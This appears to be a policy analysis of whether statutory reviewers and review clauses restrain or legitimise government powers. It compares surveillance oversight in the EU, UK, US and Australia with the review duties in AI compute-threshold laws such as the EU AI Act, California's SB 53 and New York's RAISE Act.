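The Commission completed the evaluation that the Data Retention Directive required, but left the main objection to the directive unanswered. The EU adopted the directive in March 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of who had contacted whom, when and for how long, and where mobile phones had been, but not the content of messages. Each member state chose a retention period between six months and two years. The companies had to keep these records for practically everyone, so that police could consult them when investigating serious crime.

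The directive required the Commission to evaluate it by September 2010, including its effects on companies and consumers and whether to change the list of data or the retention periods. The review clause did not specifically require the Commission to consider whether companies should keep everyone's records at all.

The Commission published its evaluation in April 2011, seven months late. Only 19 member states had supplied usable statistics. These suggested that authorities across the EU made more than two million requests for data a year. The number of requests shows how often police use a power, but not how many crimes they would have failed to solve without it. The Commission relied mainly on examples from police and prosecutors to assess this. It admitted that the evidence was limited in some respects, but concluded that retained data was valuable and that the EU should continue to require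 retention.

The evaluation contained evidence of scope creep. The directive was meant for serious crime, but eight member states required retention for all criminal offences, for crime prevention, or on general grounds of security. The evaluation also reported that about 90 per cent of the data police obtained was no more than six months old, which made the two-year maximum look excessive. The Commission said it would consider shorter periods and tighter limits on use. Peter Hustinx, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that the Commission still had not shown that retention was necessary. The Commission had proposed no revision by the time the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the directive in April 2014.

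The case began with challenges by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and by a regional government and thousands of individuals in Austria. The judges accepted that retained data could help police fight serious crime, but decided that the directive did not limit its intrusion into private life to what was strictly necessary.

| Subject | The Commission in 2011 | The Court in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
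| Usefulness | Relied on statistics and examples from member states to show that the data was valuable | Accepted that the data was useful but did not think this was enough |
| People covered | Took general retention as its starting point | Objected to keeping the records of people with no link to serious crime, even an indirect one |
| Access | Described the differences between national rules | Objected that the directive did not require prior approval by a court or independent body |
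| Length | Considered shortening the retention periods | Objected that the directive gave no objective criteria for choosing a period |

The Commission had most of the relevant facts three years before the judgment. Judges and evaluators have different jobs, but the Commission must also respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which the Court based its decision. The Charter had become binding only in December 2009, after the directive was adopted, so the evaluation was an obvious occasion to check properly whether the directive complied with it.

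The Court ruled that the directive had been invalid from the start, but companies had already kept records under it for years, and the national laws that put it into effect did not automatically lapse. A review clause had produced useful evidence that the power was too wide, but the EU-wide obligation to keep records ended only after a lawsuit.

### The omnibus packages

The Commission has recently set aside its own procedures to cut rules. In 2025 it proposed ten "omnibus" packages, each of which amends several laws at once, along with other simplification measures. It used urgent procedures for several of these proposals, citing geopolitical and economic pressure. The Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) estimates that together the proposals would save businesses and public administrations at least €15 billion a year.

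Regelrådet (2026) reported on a study of omnibus packages covering more than 50 EU laws, many of them highly technical. The Commission had not published an impact assessment with any of these packages. Among the seven member states studied, only one government had made even a preliminary assessment. The Commission prepared an impact assessment for a later omnibus on taxation, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation* (2026) reviewed a draft. The Board labelled its overall opinion "Not qualified", which apparently means it gave neither a positive nor a negative rating.

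Civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, about three sets of urgent proposals. The first was an omnibus that reduced companies' duties to report on and prevent environmental and social harm. The second changed the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of farm subsidies. The third was meant to counter migrant smuggling and included new criminal law and a larger role for Europol, the EU's police agency. The Commission had therefore skipped steps in proposals to extend police powers as well as in proposals to cut obligations.

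In November 2025 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately justified the urgency and had consulted too narrowly. Just Style's *EU Commission bypassed transparency rules for sustainability legislation* reports that Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability omnibus. It also reports that the evidence for the smuggling proposals came out late, and that the evidence for the farming changes came out only after they were approved.

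The Commission argued that its Better Regulation rules, which govern impact assessments, consultation and evaluation, are not legally binding. The European Ombudsman has consistently held that institutions should follow the rules they set for themselves, but it can only criticise the Commission publicly and cannot make it start again. In February 2026 the Commission acknowledged failures of transparency but refused to withdraw or revise the proposals. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the three cases that June, concluding that no further inquiries were justified.

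In April 2026, between these two events, the Commission announced changes to its procedures. It promised impact assessments for more proposals, but lighter ones for "targeted" changes that do not significantly alter a law's objectives. "Political context" can count as a reason for treating a proposal as urgent. Urgent proposals will normally still need some consultation and, where feasible, an impact assessment. In exceptional cases, the responsible commissioner can waive these requirements, and officials can publish their analysis up to three months after the Commission adopts the proposal.

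Minimum standards for urgent cases are better than none. But the law professor Alberto Alemanno argues in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the reform turns the omnibus shortcuts into normal practice. The Commission itself decides whether a proposal is urgent or merely targeted, and the Board cannot review that choice. Supporters of lighter regulation also criticised the reform. In *Speed Over Substance* (2026), written for a network of free-market think tanks, Saravakos warns that the Commission may sacrifice quality for speed. Impact assessments were already weak. Only about 61 per cent of those for directives issued in 2022–24 measured financial or administrative costs.

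The European Commission complains that Parliament and the Council do not assess their own amendments. Parliament used to do so occasionally but has stopped, and the Council never has. The Commission's examples of substantial amendments include extending a proposal to small or very small companies. Legislators can therefore widen a law considerably just before adopting it, without anyone estimating how many more people it will affect.

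Regelrådet also published the full study of the omnibus packages, which recommends following up on each package as soon as the legislators adopt it and fully evaluating it later. Those evaluations will be harder than usual because, without an impact assessment, evaluators have no official forecast to test and may have to reconstruct the baseline years afterwards from whatever data companies and governments have kept.

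## Whether reviewers restrain powers or legitimise them

In 2011 the European Commission published evidence that data retention had spread beyond serious crime, but still recommended keeping it. A single review can therefore show that a power has spread and also help to preserve it. The table compares the seven checks by these two effects and by the features that might explain them.

| Check | Legal mandate | Access to raw records | Who controls publication | Duty to respond | Strongest restraint | Strongest legitimation | What else explains the outcome |
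|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK terrorism reviewer | Report yearly on how the Terrorism Acts operate | Secret files, largely by convention | Home Secretary, with no fixed deadline | Replies by custom | End of suspicionless searches under section 44 | Bulk surveillance powers, 2016 | A European court ruling; party manifestos |
| Australian Monitor | Report on whether laws are necessary and proportionate | All relevant material, with power to compel | Attorney-General, within a legal deadline | No deadline in the original Act | Milder secrecy offence for outsiders, 2016 | Government kept the office while seeking new powers, 2014 | Journalists' complaints; the war in Syria and Iraq |
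| US privacy board | Advise on and oversee counter-terrorism policy | Classified files | The board, within secrecy rules | Agencies need not comply | End of bulk telephone collection, 2015 | Unanimous support for Section 702, 2014 | Snowden; a court ruling; an expiry date |
| NSL audits | Congress ordered a review of use and misuse | Individual case files | Inspector general, subject to a rare security veto | FBI replies but need not accept | End of exigent letters | Audit clause in the 2006 Patriot Act renewal | Anger in Congress |
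| FISA audits | General audit powers; an order from Congress in 2024 | Application files; for searches, government lawyers' findings | As for NSLs | As for NSLs, though the FISA court can demand answers | Stricter checks on applications | Reassuring report on searches, 2025 | FISA court orders; a changed software default |
| UK review clauses | Department reviews its own law by a set date | Whatever the department holds | The department or its minister | Minister decides whether to act | One repeal in 43 reviews, 2015–17 | Home Office report before wider surveillance powers, 2023 | Agencies' practical complaints |
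| EU evaluations | Commission evaluates laws that it proposed | Mostly statistics from member states | The Commission | None | Evidence against data retention, 2011 | The same evaluation's support for keeping it | The Court of Justice |

Only two of the restraints, on section 44 searches and on telephone records, ended a practice that Parliament or a court had authorised and that officials were using heavily. In both cases judges also ruled against the government. Most of the other restraints changed how officials apply or document a power.

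### Four views of oversight

Sinnar found a similar pattern in *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), which compared five reviews by American inspectors general. She wanted oversight to disclose what agencies do, identify wrongdoing, help victims, hold officials responsible and improve the rules. The best reviews disclosed a great deal, including figures on national security letters that campaign groups had sued unsuccessfully to obtain. Agencies also rewrote their procedures. But most victims got nothing, senior officials escaped consequences, and agencies kept nearly all their discretion.

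Sinnar (2015) argues in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* that security officials expect to be blamed for the next attack, so they accept more paperwork far more readily than they give up a power. A civil liberties office inside the agency can rarely change their minds, because it depends on their trust and cannot easily take a disagreement to Congress. An outside reviewer can publish its findings, which lawmakers, judges and campaigners can then use to put pressure on the agency. Sinnar calls this "rights by disruption". For example, judges cited an inspector general's criticism of terrorist watchlists when they let people challenge their place on the No Fly List. The government later agreed to devise a procedure that gives such people more notice.

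Margo Schlanger, who once ran the civil liberties office at the Department of Homeland Security, argues in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014) that even perfect compliance would be too modest an aim for oversight. She wrote in Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State* that hundreds of people in the intelligence agencies spend most of their working days on compliance and oversight. They check whether a practice follows the rules, but almost none of them has the job of asking whether a more protective rule would be better.

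Inspectors general have a similar bias built into their job. According to *Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026), the 1978 law that established them tasks them with finding waste, fraud and abuse and promoting efficiency. They can do all of that without considering whether the agency should have the power at all.

It is harder to show that compliance work crowds this question out. That would take a case in which legislators were ready to limit a power but settled for fewer errors in its use. The closest case is the 2024 renewal of Section 702, when a warrant requirement failed on a tied House vote and Congress adopted stricter internal rules for the FBI. But members voted directly on the warrant requirement, so compliance had hardly distracted them from the larger issue, though the internal rules may have given some a comfortable reason to vote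 no.

In Just Security's *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules*, the lawyer Jennifer Granick argues instead that the agencies' problem is that they bend the rules, not that they respect them too much. The telephone programme fits her account fairly well, since it depended on reading "relevant" to cover almost every call in America. It also fits Schlanger's, because a large compliance system policed the details of a programme that three members of the privacy board thought had no legal basis.

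The two diagnoses suggest different remedies. Schlanger wants people with civil libertarian values throughout the security agencies, according to Balkinization (2015). If Granick is right, publishing the government's legal interpretations so that outsiders could challenge them would help more. Sinnar doubts that insiders would have enough leverage. In the early years of the office that Schlanger later led, its policy adviser reported to the department's general counsel. The office also came to use some of its civil rights outreach for counter-terrorism. But Sinnar concedes that an adviser's successes are hard to see from outside.

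Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003–04, thinks oversight both constrains and strengthens the executive. *Power and Constraint* (Goldsmith 2012) describes a presidency with unprecedented powers after September 11 and an unprecedented number of checks on them. A review published by the Federalist Society separates two claims in the book. The first is that resistance to George W. Bush's policies produced agreement about which powers a President may use, which is why Barack Obama kept so many of them. The second is that Americans should be fairly relaxed about how this happened. One can believe the first claim and still be alarmed by it. Baher Azmy, a civil rights lawyer, disputes in *An insufficiently accountable presidency* that the human rights groups, lawyers and journalists whom Goldsmith praises have constrained the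 executive enough.

Blackbourn, de Londras and Morgan (2019) interviewed policy makers, practitioners and civil society groups for *Accountability and Review in the Counter-Terrorist State*. They concluded that review is "quite effective" at holding the British government to account, but open to "cynical deployment" because ministers largely decide who reviews what, whether to publish the result and whether to act on it. Reviewers concentrate on whether a measure is lawful and effective, and pay much less attention to its wider effects on society. Governments tend to ignore reviews that call for wholesale change.

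Blackbourn and Walker, in *Independent assessment of the current balance between terrorism laws and civil liberties*, view the British reviewer more favourably, counting it as a benefit that the office could "augment the legitimacy" of counter-terrorism. Walker is the reviewer's special adviser, so this is partly an insider's view. Blackbourn (2021), in *Mechanisms for Reviewing and Monitoring National Security Laws*, calls both the British and Australian offices strong and notes that Australia's has more explicit legal powers. Those powers have produced bolder recommendations, but it is hard to argue that they have led to more repeals.

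### Would the powers have been narrower without a reviewer?

The claim that reviewers legitimise powers is a little too easy to make, because it can fit any case in which a power survives review. If the reviewer approved, the approval seems to have helped, and if the reviewer objected, one can say that simply having a reviewer reassured people about the power.

A fair test has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the reviewer. The power would have been narrower without the reviewer only if legislators or judges were close to refusing or limiting it. The reviewer's verdict, or the promise of future review, must also have changed the result when nothing else would have changed it in the same way. Finally, the reviewer's later criticism must have narrowed the power less than the approval widened it.

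The American audits provide the most direct evidence. According to Sinnar, members of Congress said that requiring audits by inspectors general helped pass both the Patriot Act renewal of 2006 and the 2008 law that created Section 702. If the 2006 renewal had failed, the looser business-records power would have lapsed then instead of in 2020, so a promise of review may have helped save a power before any reviewer had looked at it. But a clause can make a bill easier to pass without being the reason it passed, and politicians like to give principled reasons for their votes. The 2006 audit requirement also led to the exposure of exigent letters, so the FBI may not have gained on balance.

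In Britain, Anderson's review of bulk powers is the best candidate for one that legitimised them. The opposition had demanded the review, and the government had no majority in the House of Lords, so ministers could have lost at least part of the bill if he had found against the powers. Without a review, Parliament would probably still have approved them, perhaps with tighter limits.

Other cases count against the claim. Australia passed two major security laws in October 2014 while the Monitor's post was vacant. The NSA collected Americans' telephone records for years while the US privacy board had no members. Goldsmith could fairly answer that the FISA court's secret approval legitimised the NSA's collection, but a power still has defenders when a reviewer is removed.

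A reviewer's approval also does not guarantee that a power will survive. In April 2026 the privacy board's staff strongly supported Section 702. Six days later, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2026) still called reform overdue. The law lapsed in June after a failed House vote, amid a fight over who should be acting head of intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). A month later Congress seemed in no hurry to restore it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). The surveillance could continue until March 2027 in any case, so a delay would not immediately interrupt it.

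The board may also have had little credibility left. Sinnar cites the law professor Trevor Morrison's argument that an office of government lawyers can legitimise a policy only if it can also refuse approval. In 2014 the board endorsed one programme six months after condemning another, which made its endorsement credible. In 2026 it had one member. If Morrison is right, a government that weakens its reviewer also benefits less from the reviewer's approval.

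In *Reflections on NSA Oversight*, Goldsmith (August 2013) predicted that within five years the NSA would have "much broader authority" to conduct surveillance inside the United States, especially for cybersecurity, along with more oversight and transparency. Oversight and transparency did increase, but by August 2018 Congress had ended the bulk telephone programme and had not given the agency a comparable new domestic power.

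Goldsmith's later claim was easier to defend. In *Three Years Later* (2016), he argued that Snowden had helped the intelligence agencies, and Techdirt's *Three Years On, It Appears Snowden's Leaks Have Damaged The NSA* (2016) quotes his view that the NSA's domestic legal authorities had become "sounder". That does not necessarily mean they had become wider. A former official who worked on privacy inside the intelligence agencies from 2006 to 2013 similarly wrote in Fortune (2017) that he had helped to put the NSA's programmes on "firmer legal ground", but that broader changes came only after Snowden's leaks.

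The evidence therefore favours a modest version of the claim that reviewers legitimise powers over the strong one. Reviewers have probably made some powers more durable by making the rules clearer and helping defenders of the powers answer critics. There is much less evidence that reviewers led legislators to allow wider powers than they otherwise would have.

### Deserved confidence and excessive caution

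Making a power more durable is a fault only if the power should be abolished. Goldsmith replies to critics that the public cannot judge a secret programme for itself, and that publishing the details would ruin the programme. He calls scrutiny by courts, committees and inspectors a "dim substitute" for open debate, but without it Congress would not grant the powers. If a power saves lives and its limits are adequate, people should be able to learn that from someone they have reason to trust.

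This is a good reply when the reviewer has seen the evidence and was free to reach the opposite conclusion. The reply gets weaker as the power changes. Section 702 has many more targets and a broader legal scope than when the privacy board endorsed it in 2014, and no later report has been unanimous. Supporters can still quote the unanimous 2014 approval because it has no expiry date.

Some people think the agencies already face too much review. After Snowden's leaks, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, argued that bureaucracies do more of what they are rewarded for and less of what they are punished for. He said the NSA had suffered far more for privacy violations than for lost secrets, so it protected Americans' data better than its own. He feared that more oversight would eventually cause a serious security failure. Goldsmith answered that the agency had every reason to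 fear a leak on Snowden's scale, which hurt it much more than an ordinary investigation of lost secrets would. He accepted that oversight can make analysts more cautious at the margin, but he regarded that caution as prudence.

The FBI's experience only slightly supports Baker's general worry. Some officials thought the fall in searches for Americans' information had gone too far, but the staff who told the inspector general about running searches reported no reluctance. Showing real harm would require finding threats that the FBI missed because an agent did not run a justified search.

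### Famous reviews are unusual ones

People remember reviews that found problems. Sinnar counted how often the American Civil Liberties Union cited inspectors general in its national security press releases from 2001 to 2011. It cited the Justice Department's inspector general 94 times, the CIA's 18 times, Homeland Security's four times and the Defense Department's twice.

These offices had broadly similar powers but used them differently. Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general for a decade, greatly expanded a special investigations unit, staffed it with former prosecutors and civil rights lawyers, and delivered more than Congress had asked for. The Defense Department's inspector general did not list detainee treatment among the department's main challenges even after the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison became public. Much of what scholars say about inspectors general is really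 about the Justice Department's office under Fine, and a legislature that copies the statute may not get an inspector general like him.

The British reviews of business regulation are probably more typical, and most of them recommended keeping the rule. Even the Justice Department's inspector general partly cleared the FBI in at least two reviews of disputed conduct, one on its investigations of domestic advocacy groups and the other on interrogations abroad.

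Selection can also hide restraint, because when review deters officials, no report records it. And it can exaggerate legitimation, because the endorsements people remember tend to come from close political fights, where approval was most likely to matter. A better study would take a set of powers, some with a reviewer and some without, and follow each for ten or twenty years from the day legislators adopted it. This could be done in Britain, where Blackbourn and colleagues found that many areas of counter-terrorism get little or no review.

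### When restraint occurred

Seven cases, chosen partly because they are well documented, cannot prove that any condition is necessary. But some conditions recur.

The most important factor is that somebody with the power to give orders used the reviewer's evidence. European judges did this with stop and search, and an American appeals court did it with telephone records. The FISA court acted on the auditors' early findings about wiretap applications. Data retention is a partial example, because the evaluation contained useful facts but the judges drew their own conclusion from them.

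Officials also gave up powers more readily when they could manage without them. ASIO had never used its detention warrant. The telephone programme was ineffective against terrorism, and some people in the intelligence agencies welcomed its end, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This helps explain the privacy board's success there, but also makes it less impressive. Disuse alone, however, did not persuade Australia's Parliament to repeal preventative detention orders.

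Access to individual records mattered in several American cases. Auditors found unreported national security letter violations by opening case files. The privacy board examined twelve supposed successes of the telephone programme before rejecting the claims made for it. Reviewers who saw only the agencies' summaries would have found it much harder to contradict the agencies.

Narrow requests did better than sweeping ones. Roger Gyles obtained gentler treatment for journalists in Australia, and Jonathan Hall's objections helped soften the British changes to TPIMs. The FBI accepted many changes to its procedures. Blackbourn and colleagues still want reviewers to have a mandate to ask fundamental questions, even though governments usually ignore the answers. They have a point, because a reviewer who asks only for what ministers will accept may never say that a power should be removed.

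For other conditions, the evidence comes from a single example each. Among the powers compared here, only the American business-records power had an expiry date that demonstrably helped to narrow it, in 2015 and again in 2020. Only the telephone programme became public through an enormous leak. Only Australia's Monitor has a standing duty to ask whether each law is still necessary, so we cannot compare it with a second country to see whether that duty makes a difference.

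Political backing may matter as much as legal design, though the best evidence comes from outside the seven cases. Goldsmith's *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, published this year in Executive Functions, describes about 20 removals, restricted budgets and several loyal appointees. Homeland Security's inspector general told Congress that the department had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases, according to Public Citizen. Yet an acting inspector general at the Defense Department still finished a very critical report on the defence secretary's use of the messaging app Signal. Goldsmith thinks this was possible partly because the leaders of both parties on a Senate committee had asked for the report. The acting inspector general's Senate-confirmed successor froze a staff proposal to evaluate military strikes on suspected smuggling boats, and apparently faced no such pressure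 from Congress.

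## Review duties in existing rules on AI computing power

Rules triggered by computing power are much newer than the surveillance laws. Most of their review dates have not arrived, so it is too early to judge the reviews by their results, but the laws already specify who will conduct them and what the reviewers must examine. None of the rules below creates a standing independent reviewer. California comes closest, with a yearly review by a department that does not enforce the law.

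| Rule | Trigger | Who is covered | Who may change the trigger | Required review | Is the reviewer independent of the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter duties | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | No |
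| EU AI Act, basic duties | About 10²³ FLOP, in guidelines | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission, in new guidelines | As above | No |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | The Legislature | Definitions, every year from January 2027 | Yes, but it is part of the state government |
| New York, RAISE Act | Closely follows California | Frontier developers | The Legislature | Annual report on AI safety | No, the regulator writes it |
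| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, with separate triggers for biological models and large clusters | Developers and owners of clusters | The Commerce Department | Regular updates to the triggers | No |
| US voluntary framework of 2026 | Top models, before release | Leading developers | The administration | Not public | Not public |

### The EU threshold and the power to move it

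The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Their providers must generally keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission (2025) describes these risks in its guidelines on the Act as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

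The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

A model can fall under the stricter duties in two ways. The law currently presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, based on criteria that include the number of users and the model's access to tools (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models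 in the AI Act*, 2024).

A scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert. Its members must be independent of AI companies, but the Commission selects them. The panel can advise on how to classify models, but it has no duty to tell Parliament or the public if the rule comes to cover too many.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts using power given to it by the legislators. Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

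Governments have been asking the Commission to change the threshold for some time. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. At the end of July the figure was still 10²⁵.

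### What Article 112 asks

The Act's review clause, set out in the European Commission's *Article 112*, contains several separate duties. These are the main ones.

| Deadline | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add high-risk areas, change the transparency duties or strengthen supervision |
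| 2 August 2028 | Whether its own AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether a separate EU agency should enforce it |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked in the first years |

None of these duties mentions the compute threshold. The Commission could examine it in the 2029 report, but it could also publish a report that looks complete without saying how many more developers the threshold had brought under the rules. The clause's closest requirement is to report how many companies are entering the market and how many of them are small.

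Several of the questions also favour expansion. The Commission must consider whether the AI Office has "sufficient powers", but need not consider whether any of those powers are excessive or unused. The question is reasonable, because a new regulator may well be too weak. But an Australian Monitor has to answer a different question, whether a law remains necessary. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, so the Commission will be reviewing itself, as it usually does with EU laws.

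The rules on delegated acts also require a review. The Commission's power to amend the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on its use of such powers nine months before that period ends. The power then continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The default was the opposite under the old British renewal votes, when the terrorism powers would have lapsed if the British Parliament had done nothing.

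The deadlines are also in the wrong order. Legislators have until about the start of May 2029 to object to the extension, but the evaluation of the whole Act is not due until 2 August. They could still respond to the evaluation by revoking the power, which they can do at any time, but the extension would already have taken effect.

### The lower EU figure and the 2026 omnibus

The AI Act does not say how much computation makes a model "general-purpose", but the Commission's 2025 guidelines give a figure. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said the guidelines would cover models that had used 10²³ FLOP and could generate language, or images or video from text. The computation figure is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge notes that a smaller variant can also count if the larger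 model behind it met the test, so using little computation does not always exempt a model.

The figure gives small developers a rough idea of when they fall outside the rules. But Parliament and the Council have no three-month veto over guidelines, so the Commission can change this figure, which affects the most developers, more easily than the one that affects the fewest. Guidelines only interpret the Act, and a court could reject the Commission's reading.

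In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through an omnibus law. Parliament had approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes, including later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The legislators left the 10²⁵ threshold and Article 112 unchanged.

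The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both the model and the system. The Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal offices during an inspection. If an inspection needs a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether the investigation is necessary.

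The law gives some protection against new uses. The AI Office may use information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, and it must publish its decisions on breaches. However, legislators expanded the Office's powers two years before the Commission has to report on whether they are sufficient. They also cited the yearly review of banned practices when they added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Few people would object to that ban, but an early use of the review clause was to justify adding to the list of banned practices.

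### California's review of its definitions

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can cross the threshold by improving an existing model, without starting another large training run. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

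The revenue threshold is a useful protection as the price of computation falls. A university that could one day afford 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents but would escape the heavier duties. However, the Legislature also stated that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", so a later law covering them would be an expansion that legislators had announced in advance.

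The review clause is the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions. For each one, the law states whom it should cover:

- "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers who are themselves at that frontier.
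- "Large frontier developer" should apply to developers with ample resources.

The department must also favour definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them and that outsiders can verify. Of these rules, this one guards best against an outdated threshold, because it gives the department a written purpose to compare the number with. If ordinary companies begin to exceed 10²⁶, the department will have a clear reason to recommend a higher figure.

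The department does not enforce the law; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue developers. But the department belongs to the same state government, and its review under the clause covers only definitions, so it need not examine whether the reports are useful or what officials do with them. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General will each publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports they receive. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law.

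Only the Legislature can change the definitions. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which proposed a Board of Frontier Models independent of the Department of Technology and yearly regulations to update the definition of a covered model. The bill could have kept its threshold current more easily, but it would also have let officials widen the law without a legislative vote. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* expresses doubt that yearly recommendations will persuade legislators to act. Britain's record with recommendations that ministers can ignore somewhat supports that doubt.

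California's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) shows the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and lists none as filed.

### New York's narrower final law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She wrote that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the final law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

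MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill applied to models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computation. The final law uses California's definition of a covered model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the law also defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, so fewer developers face the heaviest requirements. The revenue threshold is $500 million a year, as in California.

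During the negotiations, legislators reduced the number of developers covered and dropped a requirement for audits by outside firms. Those audits would have examined the developers rather than the regulator, but they would have given a later reviewer some evidence independent of both the companies and the state.

The regulator is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which previously supervised banks and insurers. The office can make rules and add reporting duties, and developers will fund it through fees. It will publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. That report could easily leave out whether the office's own demands have grown. Since the office can add duties without a new statute, the law's burden on developers could grow while its definitions stay the same.

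### Federal reporting rules, cloud customers and chips

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order told the Commerce Department to update these technical conditions regularly, so the department that collected the reports could also decide who had to send them.

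In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made such reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the reporting requirement without any evaluation of what the government had learned from it.

A separate proposal, from January 2024, would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. It began with an order that Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. Before any provider had to comply, Biden's 2023 order gave the measure a second purpose by adding a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

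The Commerce Department had not finalised this rule either when Biden left office. Trump's revocation removed the instruction on AI training but left the 2021 order in place, so the government still had a basis for identity checks. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers and to be able to shut down a customer's training run, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 53 dropped these requirements.

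Members of Congress have since focused on chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with location verification and to report chips found in the wrong place. As introduced, it would have the Commerce and Defense departments assess new security mechanisms annually for several years. The departments would recommend whether to require more of these mechanisms and whether better security would allow looser export controls. Few other review clauses in this field expressly provide for recommendations to relax a rule.

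Someone who may not buy a controlled chip can sometimes rent one in a data centre elsewhere. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips over the internet. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The voluntary framework and the withdrawn models

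In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The administration says in the order that this creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Another developer, OpenAI, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

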